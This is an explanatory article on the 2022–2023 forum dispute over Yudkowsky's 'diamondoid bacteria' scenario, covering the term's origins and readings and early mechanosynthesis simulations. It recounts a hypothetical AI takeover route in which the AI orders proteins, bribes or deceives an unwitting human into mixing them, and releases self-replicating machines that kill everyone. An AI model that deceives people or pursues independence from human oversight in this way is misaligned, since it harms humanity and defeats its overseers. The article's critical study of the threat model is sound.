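# The 2022–2023 online dispute over "diamondoid bacteria" as a way for AI to kill humanity

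## The scenario, the people and the order of events

"Diamondoid bacteria" are hypothetical germ-sized machines, made of a hard, diamond-like material, that would copy themselves using air and sunlight. The phrase comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an American writer on artificial intelligence and cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who thinks that an AI far more capable than people would by default kill everyone. In June 2022 he used the machines to illustrate how an AI could do this. Over the next year and a half, a physicist, a chemistry blogger and many commenters criticized the illustration on two internet forums: LessWrong, which Yudkowsky founded for discussion of reasoning and AI, and the EA Forum, the message board of the effective altruism movement. Defenders of the scenario answered that the critics had missed the main questions, or that very little depended on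 the chemistry.

### Item 2

The disputed passage is one paragraph in *AGI Ruin* (Yudkowsky, 2022), a numbered list of several dozen reasons to expect the first artificial general intelligence, an AI with roughly the breadth of human ability or more, to be fatal. Item 2 concerns what such a system could do if it aimed to get rid of people. Yudkowsky claims that a system with enough "cognitive power" and almost any channel to the outside world would have little trouble working its way up to "overpowering capabilities independent of human infrastructure".

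The AI's independence from people is the important part, because people run the power stations, chip factories and repair crews that keep its computers going. As long as that is true, an AI that killed everyone would soon lose its electricity, and people could still shut it down.

Yudkowsky gives what he calls his usual concrete example of how an AI could get free of all this. The AI gets access to the internet and emails DNA sequences to one of the many companies that make proteins to order and post them back. It bribes or persuades someone who has no idea they are dealing with an AI to mix the proteins. The mixture forms a "first-stage nanofactory", a crude molecular-scale factory that builds better machinery.

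That machinery builds the diamondoid bacteria. They multiply in the open air, powered by sunlight and built from carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen in the atmosphere. Perhaps they clump together into miniature rockets or jets to ride the jet stream around the planet. They get into people's blood, hide there, and strike on a timer. Yudkowsky writes that losing to such an AI looks at least as deadly as everyone on Earth dropping dead "within the same second".

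Two remarks in the item later drew criticism. Yudkowsky calls the story a "lower bound", meaning that a superintelligence could do at least this well and might find a better method. He also says that critics of earlier versions used to doubt whether even a superintelligence could work out how proteins fold, but that he hears this objection less often since AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes.

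In the next item on the list, Yudkowsky explains why the speed and completeness of the attack matter so much to him. Engineers normally learn by failing and trying again. If the first serious failure kills everyone, nobody can try again, so the builders have to get the AI's goals right on the "first critical try". He thinks this applies once an AI is clever enough, for example, to build a nanosystem with its makers' permission, or to get onto the internet without permission and pay somebody to put the ingredients together.

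### Molecular nanotechnology, nanofactories and self-replication

Scientists use "nanotechnology" broadly, to cover existing things such as carbon nanotubes, strands of DNA that fold into cubes and flasks, and microscopes that can move single atoms. *Molecular nanotechnology* is a much more ambitious proposal for machines that would build products molecule by molecule under mechanical control. The American engineer Eric Drexler introduced it to the public in *Engines of Creation* in 1986, and worked out the technical side in a 1991 thesis and a later book, *Nanosystems*.

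Chemists normally make a new substance by putting the ingredients in a flask and letting the molecules bump into each other at random until enough of them have reacted. Drexler imagined nanoscale belts, gears and arms that would instead carry reactive molecules to chosen positions and press them together, one bond after another, much as a car plant fits parts to a chassis. A *nanofactory* is a system of such machines. *"Diamondoid bacteria" nanobots* (titotal, 2023) explains the hope that a nanofactory could build many different things from the ground up, including another nanofactory.

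That last ability, *self-replication*, means making a working copy of oneself from raw materials, as bacteria do. It is powerful because the number of machines can double each round, so one machine becomes 2ⁿ after *n* rounds. Open Philanthropy, an American grant-making organisation, reviewed the field and listed the capabilities that Drexler projected in *Nanosystems*, including production systems that could double their own stock of equipment in under 10,000 seconds, a little less than three hours. At 10,000 seconds per doubling, thirty doublings would take about three and a half days and turn one factory into roughly a billion, if material and energy held out. The 10,000-second figure is a design calculation, and nobody has built such a factory.

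Self-copying is much easier for a nanofactory on a laboratory bench, supplied with purified ingredients and electricity, than for a machine that must find its own materials and power outdoors. The outdoor kind is usually discussed as "grey goo", a scenario in which tiny self-copying machines outcompete living things and consume the Earth's resources to make more of themselves. Drexler told Open Philanthropy that grey goo could not come about by accident and that somebody would have to design it deliberately. In Yudkowsky's scenario, an AI designs the machines. Like grey goo, they live off the environment, but they draw their materials from the air and are designed to kill people rather than to consume the biosphere.

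Whether any of this could work was an open question long before 2022, and Open Philanthropy found no scientific consensus on it. The organisation preferred Drexler's later term, "atomically precise manufacturing", for factory-like systems that work from a limited range of materials. It kept "molecular nanotechnology" for the older picture of small mobile assemblers, about which Drexler himself was less sure. The forum dispute mostly ignored this distinction. Open Philanthropy also described two official reports that had looked at the matter in passing. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences identified no specific technical flaw in Drexler's calculations, but held that nobody could reliably predict the speed, error rate or efficiency of the systems he described. Britain's Royal Society reported seeing no evidence in the peer-reviewed literature that such nanoscale machines were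 possible.

In item 2, Yudkowsky relies on a more confident reading of the same work. He says there has been "pretty detailed analysis" of the minimum that nanotechnology could achieve. He doesn't say in that sentence whose analysis he means, but Drexler's is the obvious candidate.

### Earlier versions

Yudkowsky's interest in the technology goes back at least to 1999. In a passage from that year, which titotal cited as an example of over-optimism in the field, he reported that Drexler expected it around 2015, but his own guess was 2010 at the latest. He was then talking about human researchers developing it on their own.

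*Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (Yudkowsky, 2008), a chapter of the Oxford volume *Global Catastrophic Risks*, describes the route through mail-order proteins. A draft (Yudkowsky, 2006) is dated 31 August 2006, so the idea is about two years older than the book. The first half of the story is the same as in the 2022 version. The AI solves protein folding, sends sequences to laboratories that deliver by courier, and finds someone it can pay, blackmail or fool into mixing the vials' contents.

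The 2008 version then proceeds in several stages. The proteins form a very primitive "wet" system, something like a ribosome (the part of a cell that assembles proteins), which can take instructions from outside, perhaps in the form of sound. This system builds a more sophisticated one, which builds a still more sophisticated one, until the AI has molecular nanotechnology. Yudkowsky imagined this taking about a week after the AI could solve protein folding. He pointed out that for a mind running a million times faster than a human one, a week would be more than 19,000 years of thinking. He called the scenario "strictly something I am thinking of" and said a cleverer mind might find something better.

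In the 2008 chapter, the AI seeks "rapid infrastructure", a means of acting on the physical world on a large scale and at the AI's own speed rather than that of human hands. Molecular nanotechnology suits this purpose because its basic operations are fast and atoms are a ready supply of identical, precise parts. This version has no airborne swarm and no timer. Once the AI has the technology, it can rearrange the matter of the solar system as it likes, and people die because they consist of atoms that it can use for something else.

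Yudkowsky retold the protein story five years later in *The Robots, AI, and Unemployment Anti-FAQ* (2013), a question-and-answer essay arguing that AI was not to blame for the unemployment of the time. Near the end, the imaginary questioner asks what happens to poor people when corporations own superintelligences. Yudkowsky answers that a superintelligence would not sit in an investment bank trading shares for its masters, but would look for the fastest route to power in the real world. In this version, an artificial ribosome that responds to sound makes second-stage nanotechnology, which makes a third stage, which makes "diamondoid molecular nanotechnology". He stops there, on the grounds that anything more advanced would be overkill from a human point of view.

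A commenter quoted this version under the LessWrong copy of titotal's article on 30 September 2023 to argue that the scenario was at least ten years old and only the expression "diamondoid bacteria" was new. The comment is right about the beginning of the story, but the end had changed more than it suggests. In the 2008 and 2013 versions, the AI gains a general power over matter, and Yudkowsky mostly leaves open how it uses that power. By 2022 he had described a particular weapon, what it feeds on, how it travels and when it attacks, and each of these details gave critics something definite to check.

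### The argument in five premises

A story is awkward to argue with, since a critic can say that it sounds far-fetched and a defender can say that the future usually does. Written out as an argument, item 2 comes to this:

1. Machines mechanically superior to living cells are physically possible.
2. There is a path to such machines from proteins that anyone can order.
3. An AI could design them without long experimentation.
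4. They could copy themselves outdoors.
5. They could kill everyone at once.

Conclusion: the AI can do without human infrastructure.

Premise 1 is only about what the laws of physics and chemistry permit. It could be true even if no one ever found a way to make the machines, and someone can accept it without agreeing that diamond, or anything like it, is the right material.

Premise 2, about that way of making them, relates to an older disagreement among specialists. Open Philanthropy distinguished "soft" approaches, which use biological molecules that assemble themselves, from "hard" ones, in which a microscope tip places atoms one at a time. Drexler favoured starting with soft machines and using them to make mature, hard ones. Richard Jones, a physicist then at the University of Sheffield, also thought the soft approach more promising, but doubted that it would ever lead to hard machines.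 Item 2 begins with proteins in a beaker and ends with something like diamond, so it depends on Drexler being right that soft machines can lead to hard ones.

Premise 3 shifts the question from chemistry to what intelligence can do without a laboratory. In the story, the AI sends off an order and what comes back works, with no failed batches. A critical LessWrong post, *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process, even for an artificial superintelligance* [sic], disputes this. It argues that even if self-replicating nanobots are physically possible, creating them would take focused physical research, which today means involving the best human-run laboratories. Yudkowsky agrees that failures would be expensive but draws a different conclusion. Elsewhere in *AGI Ruin*, he cites building nanotechnology as a task on which nobody could afford a million failed training runs, and infers that an AI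 able to do it must have carried over its skill from other, cheaper problems.

Premise 4 is that the machines can copy themselves outside a laboratory. They would have to take carbon from the air and energy from the sun, and keep doing so despite wind, rain and oxygen. If they could copy themselves only indoors, there might still be a nanofactory, but the swarm in the jet stream would have to be made elsewhere.

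As for premise 5, the machines have to reach practically everybody without being noticed. A weapon that killed only most people, or took several weeks to kill them, would leave survivors who knew they were under attack and might still shut the AI down.

The conclusion also requires the AI to replace the work people do, because an AI that wiped out humanity with a swarm and could do nothing else would soon have no electricity for its data centre. In the story, the nanofactory from the first two premises does this work, provided that a system able to build the swarm can also build generators and computers. *Making Nanobots isn't a one-shot process* summarises Yudkowsky's reasoning in much this order. The AI gets its self-replicating machines, uses them to replace everything it depended on humans for, and is then free to pursue whatever goal it has, with human extinction as the likely result.

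Yudkowsky himself has explained why adding conditions like these makes a forecast less probable. In an interview some years before the dispute, *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, Horgan asked him whether he might become a superintelligent cyborg. Yudkowsky objected to the extra word "cyborg" and cited the law of probability that the chance of A and B both happening is never greater than the chance of A alone, P(A and B) ≤ P(A). Added detail makes a story less probable even though it makes the story sound more plausible. If, purely for illustration, each of the five premises had an 80 per cent chance of being true given the ones before it, the chance of all five being true would be 0.8⁵, or about 33 per cent.

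That sum gives the probability of this route alone. An AI might become independent of people in some other way, and the conclusion would then hold even if one of the premises were false. In the same interview with Horgan, Yudkowsky described children whom charity saves from malaria and nanomachines later kill in their sleep. He immediately added a "vivid detail warning" and said he did not know whether nanomachines would be involved at all. People came to argue about how far this warning also applies to item 2.

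### The participants and the dates

The first prominent reply to *AGI Ruin* came from Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who had helped develop the method of training AI systems on human feedback. His post addressed the list as a whole and set out where he agreed and disagreed with Yudkowsky. Nanotechnology was one of many topics it covered.

Chemists and physicists objected in 2023, mostly under pseudonyms. bhauth, who blogs about chemistry and engineering, attacked the idea of self-copying machines in a post titled "grey goo is unlikely". titotal, a computational physicist who works on nanoscale simulations, claimed some understanding of most of the subject but no special expertise. titotal therefore consulted Philip Moriarty, a physicist at the University of Nottingham who had tried some of the relevant experiments and whom Open Philanthropy had also interviewed.

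titotal was motivated partly by the spread of the phrase "diamondoid bacteria". The philosopher Joe Carlsmith had used it as an example of a future technology that feels unreal but may still happen. Émile Torres, a critic of effective altruism, had cited the term as a reason to dismiss AI risk and called it "patently ridiculous". titotal wanted to know what research, if any, the term was based on.

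Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster of AI progress who then worked at OpenAI, was the scenario's most persistent defender in the discussion that followed. He thanked titotal for the article but said it missed the main points of disagreement. He thought the difficulties of human researchers did not settle what a million superintelligences could do in a few years. Yudkowsky posted a single short comment in that thread some weeks later.

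In order of date:

- 5 June 2022: Yudkowsky posts *AGI Ruin* on LessWrong.
- June 2022: Christiano replies with a list of agreements and disagreements.
- Spring 2023: bhauth posts "grey goo is unlikely" on LessWrong.
- 29 September 2023: titotal posts the investigation on the EA Forum, and Kokotajlo answers about three hours later.
- 8 November 2023: Yudkowsky comments under the article that he now mostly tries to say "covalently bonded" bacteria, after the strong type of chemical bond in which atoms share electrons.
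- December 2023: titotal publishes a second article, this time against Yudkowsky's claims about the chemical bonds in living things, and Yudkowsky defends himself in the comments.

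## What "diamondoid bacteria" refers to

Yudkowsky doesn't define "diamondoid bacteria" in item 2, so readers came to different conclusions about what the machines would be made of. This matters because some of the critics' chemical objections apply only to machines made of actual diamond.

### Where the phrase came from

titotal looked the phrase up, as anyone might with an unfamiliar technical term. Google Scholar, which indexes academic papers, had no match for it. An ordinary Google search found a small number of pages, and on all of them either Yudkowsky was using the phrase or somebody was quoting him, directly or at second hand. The earliest use titotal could find was a tweet of 15 September 2021, about nine months before *AGI Ruin*. titotal concluded that Yudkowsky had apparently invented the phrase, though someone might have said it earlier in conversation.

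Even if an exact-phrase search shows that a name is new, the idea behind it may be older. The Nanofactory Collaboration is an informal research group that grew out of work by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle in 2000. Its web page *What is a Nanofactory?* describes diamondoid medical robots about a micron across, roughly the size of a bacterium. One of them, the "microbivore", would clear up infections. A nanofactory would make these robots as finished products, whereas Yudkowsky's machines would copy themselves in the open air.

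titotal guessed that "bacteria" was poetic licence, a way to make nanobots feel more real. Bacteria are single cells that reproduce by splitting in two, and the imagined machines would fit that description only if one stretched it a long way. Still, the word tells a reader quite a lot in a short space: how big the machines are, that they multiply, and that they can get into the blood. It's also a reminder that self-copying machinery of this size already exists in nature. titotal agreed that bacteria are very impressive micro-machines and that future nanotechnology might bear some resemblance to them.

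titotal's complaint was about how the whole phrase sounds. It is scientific enough that many people would take it for an established term from a nanotechnology expert. If they then look it up and find nothing, they will assume that the writer is making things up. Marcel D, a commenter under the article, reported much the same reaction, having "long loathed" the term since realising that Yudkowsky "just made it up". There is real research nearby, on Drexler's idea of pressing molecules together one bond at a time, but it goes by the name "diamondoid mechanosynthesis". A sceptical reader would have to know that name already in order to search for it.

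The two better-known readers whom titotal quoted reacted differently to the phrase. Carlsmith listed it with whirling knives, paper clips and "tiny molecular squiggles" as examples of an "unreality" he had felt in a lot of writing about AI risk. Torres was harsher, calling it "patently ridiculous". Torres's Truthdig essay, *Does AGI Really Threaten the Survival of the Species?*, has a similar tone and opens with the mock announcement that AI is going to kill us all, including people in the Amazon rainforest, northern Siberia and Antarctica.

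The two reactions support titotal's narrower point that the wording was putting readers off before they had considered the claim. Neither is evidence about the chemistry, since many real things would sound absurd to someone hearing of them for the first time. Even if the machines were impossible, showing that AI is safe would take a further argument.

### Four readings of the phrase

A chemist would expect "diamondoid bacteria" to mean **machines built from adamantane-type cages**. Adamantane is a small, rigid molecule of carbon and hydrogen whose ten carbon atoms form a cage, and its larger relatives are made of several such cages joined together. titotal found that Wikipedia and most journal papers use "diamondoid" for this family of molecules. Their carbon atoms are arranged as in a tiny piece of diamond, but diamond itself is a continuous crystal and not a hydrocarbon, so strictly it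 isn't a diamondoid.

Few other materials qualify either. Sapphire is aluminium oxide and contains no carbon. A carbon nanotube is a rolled-up sheet of carbon atoms, with no cages of this kind, and titotal couldn't find the word "diamondoid" in any of the leading articles on nanotubes. A modified bacterium is mostly water, proteins and fats, so it resembles a diamondoid even less. It seems unlikely that Yudkowsky specifically meant this family of molecules, since nothing in his story depends on it.

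Nanotechnology advocates use "diamondoid" in a wider sense, in which "diamondoid bacteria" would be machines built from any stiff, diamond-like solid. The Nanofactory Collaboration's definition covers pure diamond and any stiff covalent solid that resembles it in strength, chemical inertness or some other important property and has a dense three-dimensional network of bonds. Its examples include carbon nanotubes, sapphire and hard ceramics such as silicon carbide. A modified bacterium doesn't count, because the group contrasts diamondoid materials with the "floppy" molecular structures of ordinary organic and biological substances.

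titotal thought this definition very far from normal usage. titotal had done a little research on aluminium oxide and had never heard anyone call it diamondoid, which is hardly surprising for a substance with neither the elements of diamond nor its structure. A LessWrong commenter noticed another odd result. Glass seems to meet the definition too, and diatoms, a common kind of algae, grow glassy shells, so one could say that diamondoid microbes already exist. Nobody thinks diatoms are what Yudkowsky was warning about. The example is a fair reminder, though, that a hard material on the outside of a cell doesn't turn it into a new sort of machine.

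Another LessWrong commenter took "diamondoid bacteria" as loose shorthand for organisms that a designer could make but natural selection could not. On this reading, the obvious example would be a bacterium that had been modified drastically enough. It would contain sapphire or nanotubes only if the designer found a use for them as parts.

This interpretation is generous, since it keeps the threat and drops the most doubtful chemistry, but it fits the text poorly. Item 2 goes from proteins to diamondoid bacteria, so Yudkowsky seems to be describing a move away from biological materials. His 2013 version also ended with "diamondoid molecular nanotechnology", the vocabulary of Drexler's followers.

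Defenders who replace diamond with something softer avoid the difficulty of making diamond, but lose one of the main reasons for expecting the machines to outperform living cells. Muireall, a commenter under titotal's article, pointed out that much of the supposed advantage of diamondoid machinery lies in its stiffness, which is meant to let parts work with atomic precision and do the same thing every time. Softer parts would probably behave much more like biology. Molecules would drift to where they were needed, each step would succeed only some of the time, and the system would need many other mechanisms for repair and recycling. Muireall added that such a system wouldn't necessarily be easier to design.

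In a November 2023 comment, Yudkowsky defined "diamondoid", in brackets, as tightly covalently bonded CHON (carbon, hydrogen, oxygen and nitrogen). This is narrower than the definition used by the Nanofactory Collaboration, whose list of twelve elements for building nanomachines also includes silicon, aluminium and boron. Yudkowsky's definition excludes silicon carbide and also sapphire, which contains aluminium. Carbon nanotubes qualify because they are pure carbon with strong bonds throughout.

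The restriction to four elements suits the story because air contains all of them. It has nitrogen and oxygen, carbon in carbon dioxide, and hydrogen in water vapour. A machine that built copies of itself out of sapphire would need aluminium, which it could not get from air.

The modified bacterium is harder to classify. A bacterium consists mostly of these same four elements, and covalent bonds hold its molecules together, so whether it counts depends on the word "tightly". Yudkowsky didn't say how tight the bonding has to be. He presumably meant a dense network of bonds running through the whole solid, as in diamond, rather than long folded chains, as in proteins. If so, the modified bacterium doesn't count.

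This last reading is probably the closest to what Yudkowsky had in mind in 2022. His sentence about the bacteria in *AGI Ruin* already mentioned CHON, which suggests that he didn't invent this reading when he wrote the definition seventeen months later, after a good deal of criticism.

### Whether "diamondoid" was the wrong word

Andrew Clough, another commenter, thought titotal was getting "a bit hung up" on the word. Clough argued that in ordinary English anyone can add "-oid" to a noun to mean something similar to the thing without being it, so a bean bag could be a "chairoid". Specialists sometimes give such words exact meanings, as happened with "planetoid", but this doesn't cancel the ordinary meaning. Most people don't distinguish speed from velocity as physicists do, and few people outside astronomy would call carbon a metal, though astronomers use the term for every element heavier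 than helium. Clough did think it good practice to avoid a clash with technical vocabulary if one knows about it and another word would do as well.

titotal answered that Clough had missed the complaint. There would have been "nothing wrong with inventing a new term" for a wide class of structures. But "diamondoid" had had an accepted scientific definition since the 1960s, and using it for something else was sloppy and confusing. This sits a little awkwardly with the article, in which titotal had called inventing new terms extremely unwise. The two complaints are about different things, however: in the article titotal objected to the new phrase "diamondoid bacteria", and in the reply to a new meaning for the old word "diamondoid".

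Clough wasn't persuaded, and replied that a word formed by the normal rules of English isn't really a new term, any more than "unwelcomable" would be. Clough also suggested that perhaps only 100,000 people know the chemists' definition.

Clough's argument is reasonable for everyday speech, and Yudkowsky can hardly be blamed for a wider usage that nanotechnology advocates had adopted before him. But item 2 isn't everyday speech, because Yudkowsky appeals there to protein folding and to detailed analysis of nanotechnology. Clough was defending cases where nobody is using the word in the formal context of the field, and a reader of item 2 could easily think Yudkowsky was. titotal didn't consider the matter very important. The researchers who had tried to build such machines had concentrated on carbon anyway, so their work was relevant under either definition.

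### Yudkowsky changes the term

In an EA Forum comment on 8 November 2023, Yudkowsky broadly endorsed a reply and wrote that he had mostly shifted to talking about "covalently bonded" bacteria, because "diamondoid" makes people "panic about the lack of currently known mechanosynthesis pathways" for tetrahedral carbon lattices. A tetrahedral carbon lattice is diamond, a crystal in which every carbon atom has four neighbours at the corners of a tetrahedron.

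The reply Yudkowsky endorsed was Kokotajlo's first comment on the article. In it, Kokotajlo distinguished between whether a nanofactory could be made of diamondoid and whether one could exist in any material, and he thought diamondoid unlikely, at about 5 per cent. Even if it were the best material in theory, he expected that something merely good enough would take far less work to achieve. titotal had made a similar guess in the article, because other materials vastly outnumber diamondoid ones and diamondoid had already proved difficult to work with. By November, both titotal, a leading critic, and Kokotajlo, the scenario's most persistent defender, doubted that the machines would be diamondoid, and Yudkowsky had broadly sided with Kokotajlo.

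Yudkowsky conceded that the word was misleading people about his claim. He also assumed that nobody currently knows how to assemble diamond in this way, which was the main finding of titotal's investigation, but he did not agree that this damaged the scenario. He described the critics as panicking, which suggests he thought they were worrying about the wrong thing. His comment is consistent with everything else in item 2. He also kept the word "bacteria", although that was the half of the phrase titotal considered a metaphor.

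titotal thought the replacement "significantly worse", since every existing bacterium is already full of covalent bonds, and this objection grew into a separate quarrel a month later. titotal also complained that the new name made it almost impossible for anyone to look up the research behind it. In correcting Yudkowsky's chemistry, titotal made a slip too, by saying that the adamantane family is not tetrahedral. The carbon atoms in adamantane have the same tetrahedral arrangement of bonds as those in diamond.

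Kokotajlo asked whether it would have been all right if Yudkowsky had just said "some sort of super-powerful nanofactory-like thing". titotal said that this would be far better, because it would convey what Yudkowsky believed without borrowing scientific terms that mislead people. Kokotajlo replied that they mostly agreed on terminology, then. They still disagreed about whether a superintelligence could build the thing, and a vaguer name gives critics less to check because it doesn't specify a material whose bond energies they can look up.

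The objection that nobody can build diamond atom by atom depends heavily on what "diamondoid bacteria" means. Doubts that the machines could copy themselves outdoors depend on it less, and doubts that an AI could develop them within a few years depend on it very little.

| Reading | Diamond synthesis | Outdoor replication | Speed of development |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adamantane-type cages | Largely applies: chemists can make the cages, but cannot join them into a working machine | Applies | Applies |
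| Any stiff, diamond-like solid | Applies to diamond; other solids have problems of their own | Applies, especially to solids such as sapphire that need elements the air does not supply | Applies |
| Engineered organism | Does not apply | Much weaker, since bacteria already multiply outdoors | Applies, though the designer could start from a living cell |
| Tightly covalently bonded CHON | Applies if the carbon has to form diamond | Applies, though all four elements are in the air | Applies |

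## Attempts to build diamond atom by atom

Yudkowsky complained that people panic over the lack of known ways to assemble diamond, but that lack was real. A small group of researchers had worked on the problem since the early 2000s. When titotal reviewed their publications in 2023, they had not yet reported placing even a few carbon atoms on a diamond surface. Their work is relevant to premise 1, that machines superior to living cells are physically possible, at least if the machines are to contain diamond. It is also a fair example of the laboratory difficulties that an AI would avoid according to premise 3.

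### Making bonds by pressing

Mechanosynthesis means making chemical bonds by pressing reactive molecules together at chosen positions. It needs an instrument that can find and touch a single atom. Researchers use scanning probe microscopes, which move a very sharp tip across a surface at a distance of a few atoms or less. A scanning tunnelling microscope measures the tiny electric current that flows between the tip and the surface, and an atomic force microscope measures the force between them. Both can show individual atoms, and a careful operator can also use the tip to move them.

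In 1990 IBM researchers wrote the company's initials in xenon atoms by sliding them across a surface with the tip of a scanning tunneling microscope. Xenon bonds to almost nothing, so this was far easier than making or breaking a covalent bond. Researchers at Osaka University did both with silicon in 2003. They pushed a silicon tip down on one atom in a silicon surface until the atom came loose and stuck to the tip, then pressed it back into the hole it had left. They used only mechanical force and applied no voltage.

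Building something requires a longer cycle, in which a tool carries one or a few atoms to the workpiece, presses them on, withdraws and has to be reloaded. This normally happens in an ultra-high vacuum, because a tool reactive enough to be useful will also react with stray molecules.

Placing an atom is difficult because the tool has to let go of it. A bricklayer holds a brick by friction, but titotal points out that friction doesn't really exist at the scale of a single atom, so the tool has to bond chemically with the atom and then break that bond at the right moment. titotal compares this to gluing your hand to a brick, gluing the brick to the wall and then ripping your hand away, which works only if your hand comes unstuck before the brick does.

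### The Nanofactory Collaboration's plan

Freitas and Merkle's group chose diamond for its strength and stiffness. titotal summarises their plan in four steps:

1. Get mechanosynthesis working on diamond.
2. Carry it out in programmed sequences, to assemble complex structures.
3. Run enormous numbers of these operations in parallel.
4. Use them to build a nanofactory.

The group expected to finish the first three steps by 2023 and to have commercial nanofactories by 2030. The third step calls for millions of assembly lines working side by side. The schedule assumed proper funding, which the Nanofactory Collaboration put at $1 million to $5 million a year. In practice, members donated time and equipment worth about $0.2 million a year from 2001 to 2007 and about $0.8 million a year from 2008 to 2010, less than $4 million in total.

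titotal went through the group's publication list and found that, as far as one could tell, every item was theoretical or computational. There were about a dozen peer-reviewed articles, mostly in journals of no great prestige, along with some book chapters and patent applications. titotal skimmed the papers and saw no obvious problems with the methods.

The most ambitious study took three years and finished in September 2007. It covered nine kinds of tooltip and 65 reaction sequences for building diamond, graphene and the tools themselves, and included calculations for the plausible unwanted side reactions. The group then had a fairly complete set of operations on paper, but no one had yet carried out any of them on diamond.

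### Two carbon atoms and a tool that won't let go

titotal picked one paper to show what this research was like. The Nanofactory Collaboration lists it as the work of David Mann, Jingping Peng, Freitas and Merkle, published in March 2004. The same study appears as a worked example in Zyvex Labs' *Simple tool for positional diamond mechanosynthesis, and its method of manufacture*, a patent on Freitas's proposed process for making such a tool. Zyvex is the nanotechnology company where Freitas and Merkle began their collaboration.

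The task was one of the simplest in mechanosynthesis. A tool carries a pair of carbon atoms (a *dimer*) to a bare diamond surface, sets it down and withdraws. The tool is a molecule made of three joined adamantane cages, with two silicon or two germanium atoms at the end to hold the dimer. Carbon normally bonds less strongly to silicon or germanium than to other carbon atoms, so the designers expected the dimer to come off the tool and stay on the diamond.

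They tested this with density functional theory, a standard approximate method for calculating how electrons arrange themselves and the energy of that arrangement. Energies at this scale are usually measured in electronvolts (eV). Breaking an ordinary carbon–carbon bond takes about 3.6 eV, while the typical thermal energy at room temperature is about 0.026 eV.

When the loaded tool touches the diamond, the dimer bonds to the surface and the energy falls by 3.53 eV with the silicon tool or 3.69 eV with the germanium one. The dimer is then bonded to both the tool and the diamond, and the next step is to pull the tool away.

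If the dimer comes away with the tool, the system returns to its starting state, and the pull only has to supply as much energy as was released on contact. If the dimer stays on the diamond, the pull must supply a further 1.85 eV for silicon or 0.66 eV for germanium, because the end state is higher in energy than the starting state by that amount.

| | Silicon tool | Germanium tool |
|---|---|---|
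| Energy released when the loaded tool binds to diamond | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Energy to pull away, taking the dimer along | 3.53 eV | 3.69 eV |
| Energy to pull away, leaving the dimer behind | 5.38 eV | 4.35 eV |
| Simulated pulls that left the dimer behind | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

The researchers concluded that the tools were "more efficient at removing dimers than depositing them", which they had not expected. Carbon–silicon bonds are generally weak, but in this molecule the bonds between silicon and the dimer turned out to be shorter and stronger than those between silicon and the rest of the tool.

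The outcome that requires less energy may not always happen, because moving atoms sometimes take the route that requires more. To see how often they do, the researchers ran five simulations of each version of the tool, following all the atoms for a trillionth of a second as the tool was pulled away. The dimer came away with the silicon tool every time. With the germanium tool, it came away four times and stayed behind once.

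From one success in five trials, the researchers estimated a success rate of about 20 per cent for germanium, though that result is compatible with anything from roughly 4 to 62 per cent. They argued that the extra energy needed was small compared with the roughly 17 eV of internal energy in the simulated system. If reviewing the paper, titotal would have asked where the 17 eV came from. That energy is also spread over many atoms, and only the part that reaches the right bonds can help. The researchers thought one success in five was good enough for a first demonstration but too inefficient for manufacturing.

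The tools could also ruin one another. Two loaded tools that meet dimer to dimer can fuse, which releases 1.64 eV for silicon and 1.84 eV for germanium. The calculated energy barrier to fusing is nearly 2 eV, enough to prevent it at room temperature, but the researchers warned that their method probably overestimated this barrier considerably. A more serious problem is that a germanium tool's dimer can strip two hydrogen atoms from the side of a neighbouring tool. The barrier to this reaction is only 0.48 eV, which ordinary thermal motion can overcome. titotal assumed that stray hydrogen in the air would ruin a tool in the same way.

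The patent calls for keeping the tools apart, which would solve this. But step 3 of the plan requires vast numbers of tools working close together, so each would need a holder rigid enough to keep it away from its neighbours.

The tool must also place the carbon atoms accurately. At room temperature, heat makes the atoms on the tool wobble by about 0.31 ångström with silicon and 0.46 with germanium (an ångström is a tenth of a nanometre). A second dimer next to the first must land within about 0.54 to 0.66 ångström of the right spot to avoid the nearest wrong arrangement. The researchers called this "only marginally adequate". They found 19 wrong arrangements for the second dimer and 35 for the third, so mistakes become easier to make as the structure grows. Some of these arrangements are very hard to undo.

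### The later simulation

The same line of research soon produced a much better result in *Theoretical Analysis of Diamond Mechanosynthesis. Part III* (2006), which studied silicon, germanium and tin versions of the tool, again on bare diamond, and simulated the atoms' motion in stages as the tool moved. titotal reports that, according to this paper, the earlier analysis was too simple and the germanium tool left its dimer on the surface every time.

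titotal found it "very weird and unlikely" that the system would end up in the higher-energy state 100 per cent of the time, but admitted to not knowing enough about how such simulations treat mechanical force. A commenter answered by bringing in vibrational energy and free energy. The energies in the table are for atoms held still, whereas real atoms vibrate. Free energy takes account of this by subtracting temperature times entropy from the energy, F = E − TS, so a state with more freedom of movement can win even if its energy is higher.

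That correction is real but probably too small to cancel the 0.66 eV. To do so at room temperature, leaving the dimer behind would have to raise the entropy by about 26 times Boltzmann's constant, which is a lot for moving two atoms from one solid to another.

A better reason not to dismiss the later result is that the retreating tool supplies energy. A system left alone tends towards low energy, but here the outcome depends on which bond breaks first. Once a gap has opened, the dimer can't get back across it. The 2004 paper also noted that the dimer might stay behind even though that outcome takes more energy. titotal was right to be suspicious of a 100 per cent success rate, but the final energies don't rule it out. Two simulations of much the same operation had given success rates of 20 and 100 per cent, and only an experiment could show which was closer to the real rate.

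### Ten months with diamond

The US National Academy of Sciences committee that had found no specific flaw in Drexler's calculations also recommended experiments to test such ideas. The Nanofactory Collaboration had one experimental team, Moriarty's at Nottingham, which joined as a result of an argument.

In 2004 Moriarty debated a supporter of molecular nanotechnology and criticized the plans in detail. He thought even placing the dimer was "practically near-impossible". Before a tool can place its dimer, a second tool has to strip hydrogen from it, and he asked how anyone would line up the two tools' tips. He also knew from experience that tips are unreliable. His group moved buckyballs, football-shaped molecules of sixty carbon atoms, across silicon surfaces, and he had lost count of the experiments that failed because a molecule stuck permanently to the tip.

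He nevertheless approved of Freitas and Merkle attempting the research. The Kurzweil Library's *How To Make a Nanodiamond*, which presents Freitas's tool-building proposal, mentions that Moriarty had posted technical objections to one of the proposal's two methods and that the two men were working through them in friendly correspondence. This led to experiments in which Moriarty's team set out in October 2008 to try the proposed reactions over five years, with about $3 million in funding, largely from a British research council.

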